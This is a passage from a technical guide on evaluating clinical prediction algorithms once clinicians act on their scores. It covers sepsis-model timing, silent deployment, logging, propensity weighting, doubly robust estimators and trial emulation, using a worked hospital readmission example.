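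### Mistimed predictions of sepsis

Doctors often suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hours before a patient meets its formal definition. A prediction made after they have ordered antibiotics may be correct but comes too late to help. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much such predictions had inflated the measured performance of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model had calculated a score every 20 minutes. They evaluated it on the highest score in each stay before a cut-off, and compared the results for all predictions with those for two earlier cut-offs.

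| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the definition and the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed one of those orders before the patient met the definition. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them. Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's apparent ability came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis.

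The health record also contains less information early in a stay, which causes part of the drop. To separate the two causes, the study compared the Epic model with a simple one that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. When predictions made after the first order were excluded, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model lost 0.09 without using any orders, the shortage of early data could explain more than half of the Epic model's loss of 0.15.

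Even with the earliest cut-off, interventions can interfere with the evaluation, since an early alert may prompt antibiotics that prevent sepsis. Kamran and colleagues expect this to have little effect, because an earlier study at the same hospital found similar accuracy after leaving out stays in which the model could have triggered an alert.

Other hospitals had the same problem with timing. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, the median warning time was 0 minutes. The usual definition of sepsis may also place onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a definition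 that many models learn to predict. A model that gave three hours' warning of that onset would still alert four hours after the clinicians would have started treatment.

The newer version seems to depend much less on late predictions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the effect of excluding late predictions depended on which order they treated as the moment of recognition. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC of 0.89, but excluding those made after the first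 lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

Sepsis-3 can also make an evaluation circular. Wong and colleagues' version counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those steps can help the patient it flagged meet the definition of sepsis. This could have happened in their study because the model was live, but sepsis was about as common after the launch as before it at every site. It could not have happened in Dutta and colleagues' study, because the hospitals hid the scores from clinicians.

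### How two biases can combine

An alert that prompts antibiotics can look like a false alarm if the drugs prevent sepsis, or like a correct prediction if prescribing them counts towards the definition of sepsis. Biases in opposite directions can offset each other, so the record can look accurate by coincidence.

In the readmission example, 116 of the 400 flagged patients return, so the recorded PPV is 29%. Suppose that many of the other 284 also visit the emergency department, where doctors can see the old score and, because of it, readmit 85 patients they would otherwise have sent home. The record now contains 201 returns, a PPV of 50%. This matches the untreated PPV, so an evaluator might conclude that the record needs no correction.

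An evaluator who corrects for the follow-up appointments but does not know about the emergency doctors would do worse than one who corrects for neither. Suppose the extra readmissions are spread evenly, so that they include 14 of the 48 patients who had no follow-up and would not otherwise have returned. Two of the 14 are frail. Among patients without follow-up, the record then shows 16 of the 20 frail patients (80%) and 30 of the 60 others (50%) returning. Weighting these patients by their propensities, which earlier gave the correct 50%, now gives 65%, because it removes the bias that lowered the figure but not the one that raised it.

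If the hospital later hid the old score from its emergency doctors, the recorded PPV would fall from 50% to 29%, and the algorithm would seem to have suddenly failed. Feng and colleagues note that many of these biases change over time as clinicians use the algorithm differently or developers update it, so two biases that cancel out this month may not next month.

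## Deciding which biases to prevent and which to adjust for

A hospital can run the algorithm so that a bias never arises, or it can let the bias arise and correct the figures afterwards. Both need planning before launch, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a year later why a clinician booked an appointment. Feng and colleagues add that a hospital has more options then than it will once the algorithm is running.

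### Three questions for each arrow

The causal graph helps with the choice because most biases come from a particular arrow. In the readmission example, the evaluator adds the missing arrows, such as one from the old score to the emergency doctor's decision to readmit. For each arrow that causes a bias, the evaluator then asks:

1. Can the hospital remove the arrow by changing how it runs the algorithm? If so, it should prevent the bias.
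2. If not, do the records contain variables, fixed before the decision, that block the arrow's effect? If so, the evaluator can adjust for them.
3. If neither works, can the hospital randomise? If not, the evaluator has to accept the bias and state its likely direction and size.

The hospital can hide the old score so that it doesn't influence the emergency doctor. It can't stop the prediction from influencing follow-up appointments without defeating the purpose of the tool, so that bias needs adjustment. Comparing patients who are equally frail and have the same score removes the bias, as long as nothing else influenced both the appointment and the risk. If clinicians also had unrecorded reasons for booking an appointment, such as a patient living alone, adjustment fails and the third question applies.

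Prevention comes first because the hospital can check that it worked, for example by looking at whether the old score is on the emergency department's screens. Adjustment relies on exchangeability, which nobody can confirm from the records.

### Preventing bias through how the algorithm runs

Selective querying disappears if the algorithm runs automatically on every eligible patient. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe software that does this at Stanford Health Care. It starts a model at set intervals, for example every 15 minutes for a whole hospital unit, or when a clinician takes a certain step in the patient's record. The choice of step determines which patients the algorithm covers. The 12 models they used to test the software predicted laboratory results, and each ran when a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test, so patients whose clinicians didn't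 order it got no prediction. For readmission, the discharge order is a good trigger because every patient who goes home should have one.

Cloud computing for the 12 models cost less than $300 over five weeks. Staff cost more, since the hospital needs data scientists, engineers and specialists in its record system and network security. Selective querying can also return even when models run automatically. Corbin and colleagues found that their models did better on patients with more data, and suggest that hospitals could withhold predictions when too much is missing. A hospital that does this should log each withheld prediction and follow up those patients' outcomes too.

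A trigger also fixes when the prediction is made, which prevents mistimed use. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London made predictions of length of stay at admission for 1,052 admissions over six months. A prediction made that early can't use anything staff learn later. A readmission score calculated at discharge can use information from the whole stay, but leaves little time to find an appointment.

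The remedy for a circular definition depends on whom the score influences. If it influences a clerk who decides whether a return counts as unplanned, the hospital can give that job to people who can't see the score. If an old score leads an emergency doctor to readmit a patient, the outcome itself has changed, and reclassifying the return can't undo the admission. To prevent this, the hospital has to hide old scores from the emergency department, which may deprive doctors of useful information.

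Hiding the score from the judges takes care, and it can fail. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three judges assessed diagnoses by doctors with and without AI suggestions. The software also generated suggestions for the unassisted consultations, so the judges received the same kinds of material for every case, with no indication of which doctors had seen the suggestions. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared answers from models with and without access to clinical guidelines, and deleted the citations that would have shown which answers were which. Expert raters still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so the study did not rely on their ratings to draw causal conclusions.

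A hospital can run the same check by asking its panel to guess which patients the algorithm flagged. Some correct guesses are harmless, because flagged patients tend to look frailer.

If an algorithm is updated, a PPV calculated over a year may mix several versions. Freezing the algorithm prevents this, but Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, warn that a frozen algorithm can get worse as patients and clinical practice change. The alternative is to label every prediction with its version and analyse the versions separately, which leaves fewer patients for each. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, built this labelling into software that tests AI on pathology slides. It identifies each job by slide and model version, so it skips slides that the current version has already scored but creates a new record when the version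 changes.

### What to log

Logging removes no arrows, but it makes adjustment possible and shows whether prevention worked.

| Log entry | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The output and the inputs behind it | Estimate how likely clinicians were to treat patients with that score and those characteristics |
| The algorithm's version | Keep results from different versions apart |
| The times of the prediction and the decision | Exclude predictions that came after the decision |
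| What appeared on whose screen, and when | Separate scores that could have influenced the decision from scores nobody saw |
| The decision and the reason for it | Adjust for things the clinician noticed |

Corbin and colleagues' software saves each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs. For a readmission model, a second program could then look up whether the patient returned within 30 days.

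The time a prediction is displayed needs its own entry because the prediction can be ready before anyone sees it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Staff who shadowed the clinicians found that slow computers were delaying the tool's feedback, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed.

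The reason for the decision is the hardest entry to collect well. A short menu at discharge, with options such as "lives alone", "patient declined" and "no appointment free", could capture a confounder that would otherwise go unrecorded. But it adds work to every discharge, and a busy clinician may just pick the first option.

Logging should start before clinicians can see the algorithm's score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that an evaluator can't determine what would have happened without the algorithm from post-launch records alone, unless there is an experiment or further assumptions are made. The evaluator also needs variables, recorded both before and after the launch, that account for its whole effect on outcomes.

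In the readmission example, adjusting for frailty and the appointment is enough if the score affects patients only through appointments and clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for booking them. After the launch, 35% of frail patients with an appointment return, compared with 70% of those without one. Among patients who are not frail, the figures are 15% and 30%. Before the launch, clinicians followed up 60% of frail patients and 20% of the others. Applying the later risks to the earlier booking rates gives 98 frail patients and 54 others who would have returned. The total of 152 is the correct figure for usual care. The calculation requires records of who had an appointment before the launch, but not of their outcomes.

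### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the hospital runs the algorithm on live cases but hides its output from the people making decisions. Other names for it include "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*).

Hiding the prediction from clinicians removes interfering interventions because the prediction's only outgoing arrow in the original graph leads to treatment, through the clinician who reads it. The algorithm then can't prompt an appointment that prevents the readmission it predicted. Hiding the prediction from everyone also stops emergency doctors from acting on it and insurers from basing payments on it.

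Ordinary care still changes outcomes during a silent deployment, so the deployment would give the usual-care PPV of 38%. Estimating the untreated PPV of 50% still requires adjustment for frailty, but the adjustment is more precise because 240 of the 400 flagged patients have no follow-up, compared with 80 once clinicians see the score. This reduces the standard error of the adjusted PPV from about 6 percentage points to 3.

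Silent deployment can also reveal faults unrelated to clinicians' behaviour. When Corbin and colleagues silently deployed their 12 models, every model's AUC was between 1 and 8 points lower than on past records. They suggest several reasons, including that some data in the research database may not have been available at the moment of prediction. If clinicians had seen the output, the AUCs would have been harder to interpret, because the models were meant to discourage tests with predictable results and the easiest cases would have been missing from the record.

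A silent deployment provides no evidence about how people respond to the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can't directly show whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. The silent deployment also ends once clinicians see the output, because the predictions can then influence treatment. Its results remain useful as a baseline, but they describe the patients and practice of that period. To continue part of the comparison, the hospital would have to keep hiding the score for some patients, who form a hold-out group.

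Chatbots need a variant, because they produce nothing until someone asks a question. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery before questioning the chatbot. Its answers therefore could not influence the decision about that patient, but participants could have applied what they learned to the next one. They also chose what to ask, which allows selective querying, and judged for themselves whether the chatbot agreed with the attending doctor.

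Hiding the output can be hard to justify if the algorithm might already be good enough to help. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that silent deployment complicates informed consent and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better for patients). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent studies in the US usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the reviewers must decide whether the system is legally a medical device.

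Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that methods vary and that no formal guidance exists. Readers of such a study should therefore check who could see the output, and whether that included the people who decided the outcome.

### Variables to leave out of the adjustment

Adjusting for every variable in the log that predicts readmission can create a bias where there was none.

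Suppose nurses record whether each patient's symptoms are under control a week after discharge. Of the 200 frail flagged patients, 20 had no follow-up. Ten of those 20 had uncontrolled symptoms, and 9 of them returned to hospital. The other ten had their symptoms under control, and 5 of them returned. The untreated risk is therefore 14 out of 20, or 70%, which is correct. Of the 180 patients with a follow-up appointment, only 18 had uncontrolled symptoms, because follow-up improved their symptoms.

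An analyst who adjusts for the first week reweights the 20 untreated patients to match all 200, of whom 28 had a bad week and 172 a good one. The estimated untreated risk becomes (28 × 90% + 172 × 50%) / 200, or 56%. This is too low because the appointments produced some of those good weeks, and patients would have had fewer of them without treatment. Combined with the correct 30% risk for the patients who aren't frail, it gives an untreated PPV of 43% instead of 50%.

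The first week is a consequence of treatment, because the prediction prompted the appointments and the appointments changed the first week. Van Geloven and colleagues rule out such variables, even though this one looks like a confounder because it is associated with both follow-up and readmission. For a one-off decision such as booking an appointment, the analyst can avoid such consequences by using only variables whose values were fixed before the clinician saw the score. For a long-running exposure, the dates are not enough. In the UK model of COVID-19 deaths, smoking and respiratory disease have the same date, although years of smoking could already have caused the disease.

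Restricting the analysis to certain patients can cause a similar bias. Suppose nurses keep a watch list of patients who either have a very high score or look unwell. Patients on the list with lower scores are there because they looked unwell, so many of them return. An evaluator who studies only the patients on the list will find that the score barely separates high-risk from low-risk patients, even if it works well across the hospital.

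Van Geloven and colleagues describe the same mechanism, called collider bias, in a hypothetical COVID-19 app that attracts both people who exercise little and people with symptoms. Among its users, exercise would appear to raise the risk of infection.

### Using staff knowledge

A hospital can't investigate every possible arrow in a causal graph, so Feng and colleagues suggest asking the people involved which biases are unlikely or preventable. Billing staff can find out whether any insurer's payment rules refer to the score, and discharge nurses know whether patients ever see it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend that the team follow hospital announcements, since administrators and clinicians can often foresee how a new policy will affect an algorithm. They also suggest that, when performance drops, the team draw a diagram of possible causes, similar to a causal graph.

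Staff judge more reliably whether an arrow in a causal diagram exists than how much it matters. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent trial on 523 kidneys. The team suspected, and then confirmed, that the new patients were younger, that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right and that the images had been processed differently. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Saving the new images in the same file format as the old ones raised it to about 0.85, and the model did just as well without age and side.

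Clinicians may also misjudge their own behaviour. A doctor might sincerely report ignoring the score while booking far more appointments for patients just above the alert threshold than for those just below it. The evaluator should check the records for signs of a bias before ruling it out on someone's word.

### A triage table for the readmission model

The table applies the procedure to the readmission example, assuming that patients never see the score and no insurer uses it. The sizes come from the worked examples, so another hospital would have to estimate its own.

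| Bias | Likely size | Decision | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering interventions | Large: recorded PPV of 29% against an untreated 50% | Adjust | Deploy silently first; after launch, log scores, frailty and appointments, and weight by propensity |
| Unrecorded reasons for follow-up | Unknown; about 10 points if as strong as frailty | Randomise | Log reasons, and assign follow-up by chance where clinicians are undecided |
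| Selective querying | Up to 20 points if clinicians query only frail patients | Prevent | Run the algorithm at every discharge |
| Mistimed use | Small if the trigger works | Prevent | Fix the prediction to the discharge order |
| Circular definitions | Up to 21 points if emergency doctors readmit 85 extra patients | Prevent | Hide old scores from the emergency department |
| Returns to other hospitals | 6 points if a fifth of returning patients go elsewhere | Adjust | Phone a random sample of patients after 30 days |
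| Mixed versions | Unknown | Prevent | Freeze the algorithm during the evaluation, or label versions |
| Recording errors | Probably small, as admissions are well documented | Accept | Review a sample of records from each ward |
| Patients changing hospitals because of the algorithm | Probably negligible | Accept | Compare how often flagged and unflagged patients leave |
| Payment rules tied to the score | None at present | Accept | Ask billing staff again each year |

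The hospital should hide the old scores before anyone relies on the weighted results, because weighting can't remove the emergency doctors' extra readmissions. The evaluation should then include only patients discharged after the change, because emergency doctors may already have seen the scores of patients discharged in the 30 days before it.

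## Adjusting observational records for treatment decisions

Once emergency doctors can no longer see old scores, the follow-up appointments cause the largest remaining bias in the readmission records. The evaluator has to estimate what the PPV would have been if none of the 400 flagged patients had had an appointment, using the 80 who had none, of whom 32 returned.

Every method of adjusting for treatment decisions relies on exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Consistency is the assumption that a patient's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the treatment on record. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, warn that this fails when one label covers several versions of a treatment. "No follow-up" would be such a label if some patients without a hospital appointment saw their family doctor that week.

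### Dropping the treated patients

The simplest method drops the 320 patients who had an appointment and reports the return rate among the other 80. That gives 40% instead of the true 50%, because few of the 80 are frail.

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, used simulations to measure how much treatment distorts the results of a validation study. They fitted a model to untreated people, then tested it on 1,000 new people, half of whom received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. The table shows three of their 15 scenarios. Each cell gives the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes (O:E), which is 1 when predictions are right on average, followed by the AUC.

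| Analysis | Chance decides who gets treatment | People at higher risk get it more often | About 95% of people above 18% risk get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated (the right answer) | 1.00; 0.67 | 1.00; 0.67 | 1.00; 0.67 |
| Treatment ignored | 0.79; 0.66 | 0.76; 0.63 | 0.72; 0.59 |
| Treated people dropped | 1.00; 0.67 | 1.01; 0.65 | 1.01; 0.60 |

An evaluator who ignored treatment would conclude that a sound model overestimates risk by 27% to 39%. Excluding treated people corrects both the O:E ratio and the AUC if treatment was assigned at random. Otherwise it corrects the O:E ratio but not the AUC, because few high-risk people remain and the rest are harder to tell apart by risk.

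The ratio recovers because treatment in these scenarios depended only on variables the model already used. The same would happen with the readmission algorithm if frailty were one of its inputs. It would assign a risk of 70% to frail patients and 30% to the others. The average predicted risk for the 80 untreated patients would be 40%, matching the proportion who returned. The algorithm would look perfectly calibrated, even though the PPV calculated from the same patients would be 10 points too low.

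### Modelling outcomes and weighting patients

Outcome modelling estimates the missing untreated outcomes. The evaluator first calculates the risk for each kind of patient from those who did not receive follow-up. Of these, 14 of 20 frail patients returned (70%), as did 18 of 60 others (30%). The evaluator then applies these risks to all 400 flagged patients, treated or not. That gives 140 returns among the 200 frail patients and 60 among the 200 others, so the untreated PPV is 200 out of 400, or 50%. With dozens of variables instead of one, the evaluator estimates the risks by regression instead of simple division.

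Inverse propensity weighting changes how much each patient counts and leaves the outcomes unchanged. A frail patient had a 10% chance of going without follow-up, so each of the 20 frail patients who went without it stands for 10 frail patients. The other patients had a 30% chance, so each of the 60 who went without follow-up stands for 3.33. The 14 frail patients who returned count as 140 and the 18 others who returned count as 60, which again gives a return rate of 50% (200 of 400).

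Neither method requires the algorithm itself to use frailty. Boyer and colleagues show that the evaluator can adjust for more variables than the algorithm sees, and that the evaluation is still valid even if the algorithm is badly built.

Weighting reduces precision, and evaluators often express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 400² / 2,667, or 60, so the 80 untreated patients give about as much precision as 60 patients with equal weights.

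The two methods give exactly the same result in this example because frailty is the only variable and both account for it correctly. In real records, each method depends on a different model, and either model can be wrong. Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when the evaluator knows a lot about how people chose the treatment or when the outcome is rare, and outcome modelling when the causes of the outcome are well understood.

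### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer on average in large samples if either one is correct. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out versions for several measures of accuracy. For each patient, the evaluator calculates

φ = m(X) + U × (Y − m(X)) / (1 − π(X))

where m(X) is the outcome model's estimate of untreated risk, π(X) is the propensity, Y is 1 if the patient returned and 0 otherwise, and U is 1 if the patient had no follow-up and 0 otherwise. A treated patient's φ is just the outcome model's estimate. An untreated patient's φ also includes that model's error, scaled up to stand for similar patients who had an appointment.

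- The untreated PPV is the average of φ over flagged patients.
- Calibration under no treatment compares the average of φ, over patients whose scores fall in a given band, with the scores in that band.
- Untreated sensitivity is the sum of φ over flagged patients divided by the sum over all patients, flagged or not.

For performance under follow-up instead, U marks the patients who had an appointment, π(X) replaces 1 − π(X), and m(X) estimates the risk with follow-up.

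Suppose the outcome model ignores frailty and predicts a 40% risk of return for everyone. It then predicts 8 returns among the 20 untreated frail patients, but 14 occurred. The 6 extra returns, each weighted by 10, add 60. Among the other 60 untreated patients it predicts 24 returns, but 18 occurred, which subtracts 6 × 3.33, or 20. The net 40 returns, divided by all 400 patients, raise the estimate from 40% to 50%.

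| Outcome model | Propensity model | Outcome modelling | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses frailty | Uses frailty | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores frailty | Uses frailty | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses frailty | Ignores frailty | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Ignores frailty | Ignores frailty | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Boyer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the true untreated AUC was 0.784. The unadjusted records gave 0.742, and weighting with a wrong propensity model gave 0.762. The doubly robust estimate was 0.782 or 0.783 when one of its two models was wrong. According to the tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, the doubly robust estimate is also at least as precise as weighting alone if both models are right.

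Suppose the algorithm has no data on who is frail and scores all 400 flagged patients between 40% and 60%. The record shows 29% returning, so the algorithm seems to overestimate risk by about 21 points. The calibration estimate, which is the average of φ, is 50%, in the middle of the band. Coston and colleagues calculate its standard error by dividing the variance of φ by the number of patients in the band and taking the square root, which gives 6 points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 62%, which excludes the 29% on record but includes the 40% that comes from dropping the treated patients.

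Adjustment can change which model an agency prefers. Coston and colleagues used over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. They trained one model on all calls and another only on calls that staff did not investigate, and both predicted whether someone would call again about the same child within six months. The model trained on all calls looked better on the raw record, and the two looked alike when judged only on calls without an investigation. With doubly robust adjustment, the model trained on uninvestigated calls looked better.

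Nobody could check this against the true untreated outcomes, so Coston and colleagues instead looked at children whom social workers later placed outside the home, assuming that those children had been at high risk. If half of all calls were selected for investigation, the favoured model would have identified 73% of these cases and the other a little over half.

### How a trusted algorithm uses up the evidence

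Suppose clinicians follow up all 200 frail patients and, as before, 70% of the others. Outcome modelling then has no data on untreated frail patients, and weighting would require dividing by zero. The records still show that 30% of the other patients return if they are not followed up. For the frail patients, that figure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the untreated PPV lies between 15% and 65%. If follow-up never causes a return, the lower limit rises to about 33%, because 70 frail patients returned despite being followed up.

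Software may give no warning of this. A regression fitted to the 60 remaining patients can't estimate the effect of frailty, and a program that drops the variable will predict 30% for everyone.

The evidence weakens long before it disappears. The top row of the next table describes the silent deployment, when clinicians followed up 20% of the patients who weren't frail. In the other rows, they follow up 70%.

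| Frail patients with follow-up | Frail patients without | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Standard error of the PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 2.5 | 213 | 3 points |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 60 | 6 points |
| 95% | 10 | 20 | 34 | 8 points |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 8 | 16 points |
| 100% | 0 | Undefined | None | No estimate |

With only two untreated frail patients, the estimated PPV will be about 15% if neither returns, 40% if one does and 65% if both do.

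When clinicians trust an accurate algorithm, they leave untreated only the patients it rates as safe. New records then no longer show how the other patients fare without treatment, which is needed to evaluate the algorithm. A bad algorithm remains easy to evaluate if clinicians ignore it, because it doesn't affect who is treated.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues found that weighting performed poorly in their scenario with a treatment threshold. The weighted AUC was 0.57, further from the true 0.67 than the 0.59 they got by ignoring treatment. The O:E ratio was close to 1 on average, but its standard deviation across simulated samples was 0.44, compared with 0.09 when nobody had treatment. Capping the largest weights reduced the standard deviation to 0.17 but raised the AUC only to 0.60. Capping also brings back some of the bias. In the original example, capping the hospital's weights at 5 gives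 an untreated PPV of 43%, most of the way back to the uncorrected 40%.

Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases that are almost certain to receive treatment, arguing that the decision-maker doesn't need a risk score for them. In the readmission example, that would give a PPV of 30% for the patients who aren't frail and no estimate for the other half of the alerts. The argument is also weaker if clinicians became certain about treatment because of the score.

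### Treatments that start later

The case so far involves one decision per patient, made at discharge. But a patient who goes home without an appointment may get one a week later because their symptoms worsen. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends weighting to treatment strategies that last for weeks or years, such as "no follow-up at any time in the 30 days".

The evaluator follows each patient from the moment of prediction and stops counting them when they deviate from the strategy, which is called artificial censoring. Each patient who keeps to the strategy gets a weight of one divided by their probability of having kept to it up to that point. A frail patient without an appointment at discharge starts with a weight of 10. If half of the patients with uncontrolled symptoms get a late appointment after a week, the weight of a frail patient with such symptoms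 who still has none doubles to 20.

Adjusting for first-week symptoms was a mistake when evaluating the decision at discharge, because the appointments affected those symptoms. For the decision a week later, the symptoms are a confounder, so the evaluator has to adjust for them. Weighting each decision separately, using only what clinicians knew before it, lets the evaluator leave the symptoms out of the first adjustment and include them in the second.

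In simulations, Keogh and van Geloven compared their method with the common shortcut of keeping only people who followed the strategy. For predictions of risk without treatment, the shortcut made a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated and exaggerated how well it ranked people. Their method's weighted estimates were correct. When the simulations violated the method's assumptions, its estimates were also biased, but less than the shortcut's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

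They then applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list, which averaged 54% without a transplant and 12% with an immediate one. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, with a c-index (the equivalent of the AUC for the timing of events) of 0.75. For risk after a transplant it was 0.56, little better than chance, and someone allocating livers would need to know both figures.

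The R package *ipeval* now supports this kind of validation, but a poor result can still be hard to interpret. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) used similar weights to test a cardiovascular model that took its treatment effects from published research. The weighted results differed from the predictions, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was miscalibrated or the weighting had failed.

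### Predicting who benefits

A hospital with few follow-up appointments may want to know which patients would benefit most from one, which a risk score doesn't show directly. A treatment benefit predictor estimates the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. No patient is observed both ways, but the evaluator can estimate the difference with two outcome models, subtracting the predicted risk with follow-up from the predicted risk without it. Follow-up lowers the risk by 35 points for frail patients (from 70% to 35%) and by 15 points for the others (from 30% to 15%).

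*Evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (Xia, Sadatsafavi and Gustafson, 2025) examines two measures. The first is calibration, which is good if patients with a predicted benefit of, say, 20 points gain 20 points on average. The second, the concentration of benefit index, measures how well the predictor ranks patients by benefit. If two flagged patients are drawn at random and the one with the higher predicted benefit gets the only appointment, the average gain in the example is 30 points. Choosing by coin toss gives 25, so the index is 1 − 25/30, or 0.17.

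Both measures need full adjustment for confounding, and the errors from incomplete adjustment are hard to foresee. Xia and colleagues used an artificial population to evaluate predictors of who would benefit from an inhaled lung drug. Wealthier patients were more likely to get the drug, and wealth also affected lung function. When the evaluation did not adjust for wealth, the drug seemed more beneficial than it was. The index for one predictor fell from 0.61 to 0.33, which made it seem much worse at ranking patients. Another predictor, built without considering wealth, looked well calibrated because the evaluation left out wealth too.

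### Emulating a trial of the algorithm

An evaluator can also use records to estimate whether adopting an algorithm would improve outcomes before anyone has used it. In *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019) describe how to emulate a trial that assigns patients either to a rule based on predictions or to standard care. In their example, the rule gives patients with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, one type of drug if their predicted risk of major surgery is low and a combination if it is high.

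The standard-care arm is the whole cohort, whatever treatment each person received. The expected outcome in the other arm is

Pr(low risk) × E[Y(A) given low risk] + Pr(high risk) × E[Y(B) given high risk]

where A is the treatment that the rule gives to low-risk patients and B the one for high-risk patients. Each term needs adjustment for confounding within its own risk group.

In the hospital's records from before the launch, 152 of the 400 flagged patients returned, which is the standard-care result. Among those who had follow-up, 42 of the 120 frail patients returned (35%), as did 6 of the 40 others (15%). Applying each rate to its group among all 400 gives 100 returns if every flagged patient had an appointment, 52 fewer than under standard care. Unflagged patients get no appointment in either arm, so they don't affect the difference.

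Sachs and colleagues allow a grace period for treatment to start, two weeks in their example, and count anyone who has the outcome during it in both arms. Otherwise, a flagged patient who returns on day 2, before any appointment could take place, would count only as untreated and make follow-up look better than it is. Because the same people contribute to both arms, the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty for the whole comparison, for example by repeatedly resampling patients and redoing the comparison.

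The result of 100 depends on the assumption that clinicians follow the algorithm. Yang and colleagues point out that records from before a launch contain no decisions made with the model, so the evaluator has to find out how clinicians respond to it from another source or assume a response. The table applies their distinction between intended and received treatment to the example, assuming that patients who miss appointments are otherwise like those who attend.

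| How the hospital uses the algorithm | Returns among the 400 |
|---|---|
| Not at all, as recorded | 152 |
| Clinicians book every flagged patient, and all attend | 100 |
| Clinicians book every flagged patient, and one in ten doesn't attend | 110 |
| Clinicians book 90% of frail patients and 70% of the others, and all attend | 116 |
| The same bookings, and one in ten doesn't attend | 124 |

An overall adherence rate is not enough for this calculation. Booking 70% of the frail patients and 90% of the others also gives an overall adherence of 80%, but leads to 124 returns instead of 116 if everyone attends.

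A strict treatment threshold can make the emulation impossible. Janse, Stel and colleagues (2024), in *When impact trials are not feasible*, divide past patients by whether their treatment matched the model's recommendation. They stress that adopting the model would change care only for those whose treatment did not match. To predict the effect on those patients, the evaluator needs similar patients who received the recommended treatment, and a strict threshold may leave none.

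Suppose a hospital booked follow-up only for patients who scored above 10 on the LACE index. If a new algorithm recommends follow-up for a patient who scored 8, the records contain no outcomes for patients with that score who had an appointment. They can show the results of the algorithm's advice only where it matches the old rule, and following it there would not change anyone's treatment. Comparing treated high-risk patients with untreated low-risk ones doesn't solve this, because the two groups have no LACE scores in common.

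Even where an emulation works, van Geloven and colleagues still want a randomised trial that compares hospitals using the model with hospitals that don't.

### Checks to report with the estimate

Readers can learn little from an adjusted PPV unless they can see how the evaluator calculated it, so an evaluation report should include at least four checks.

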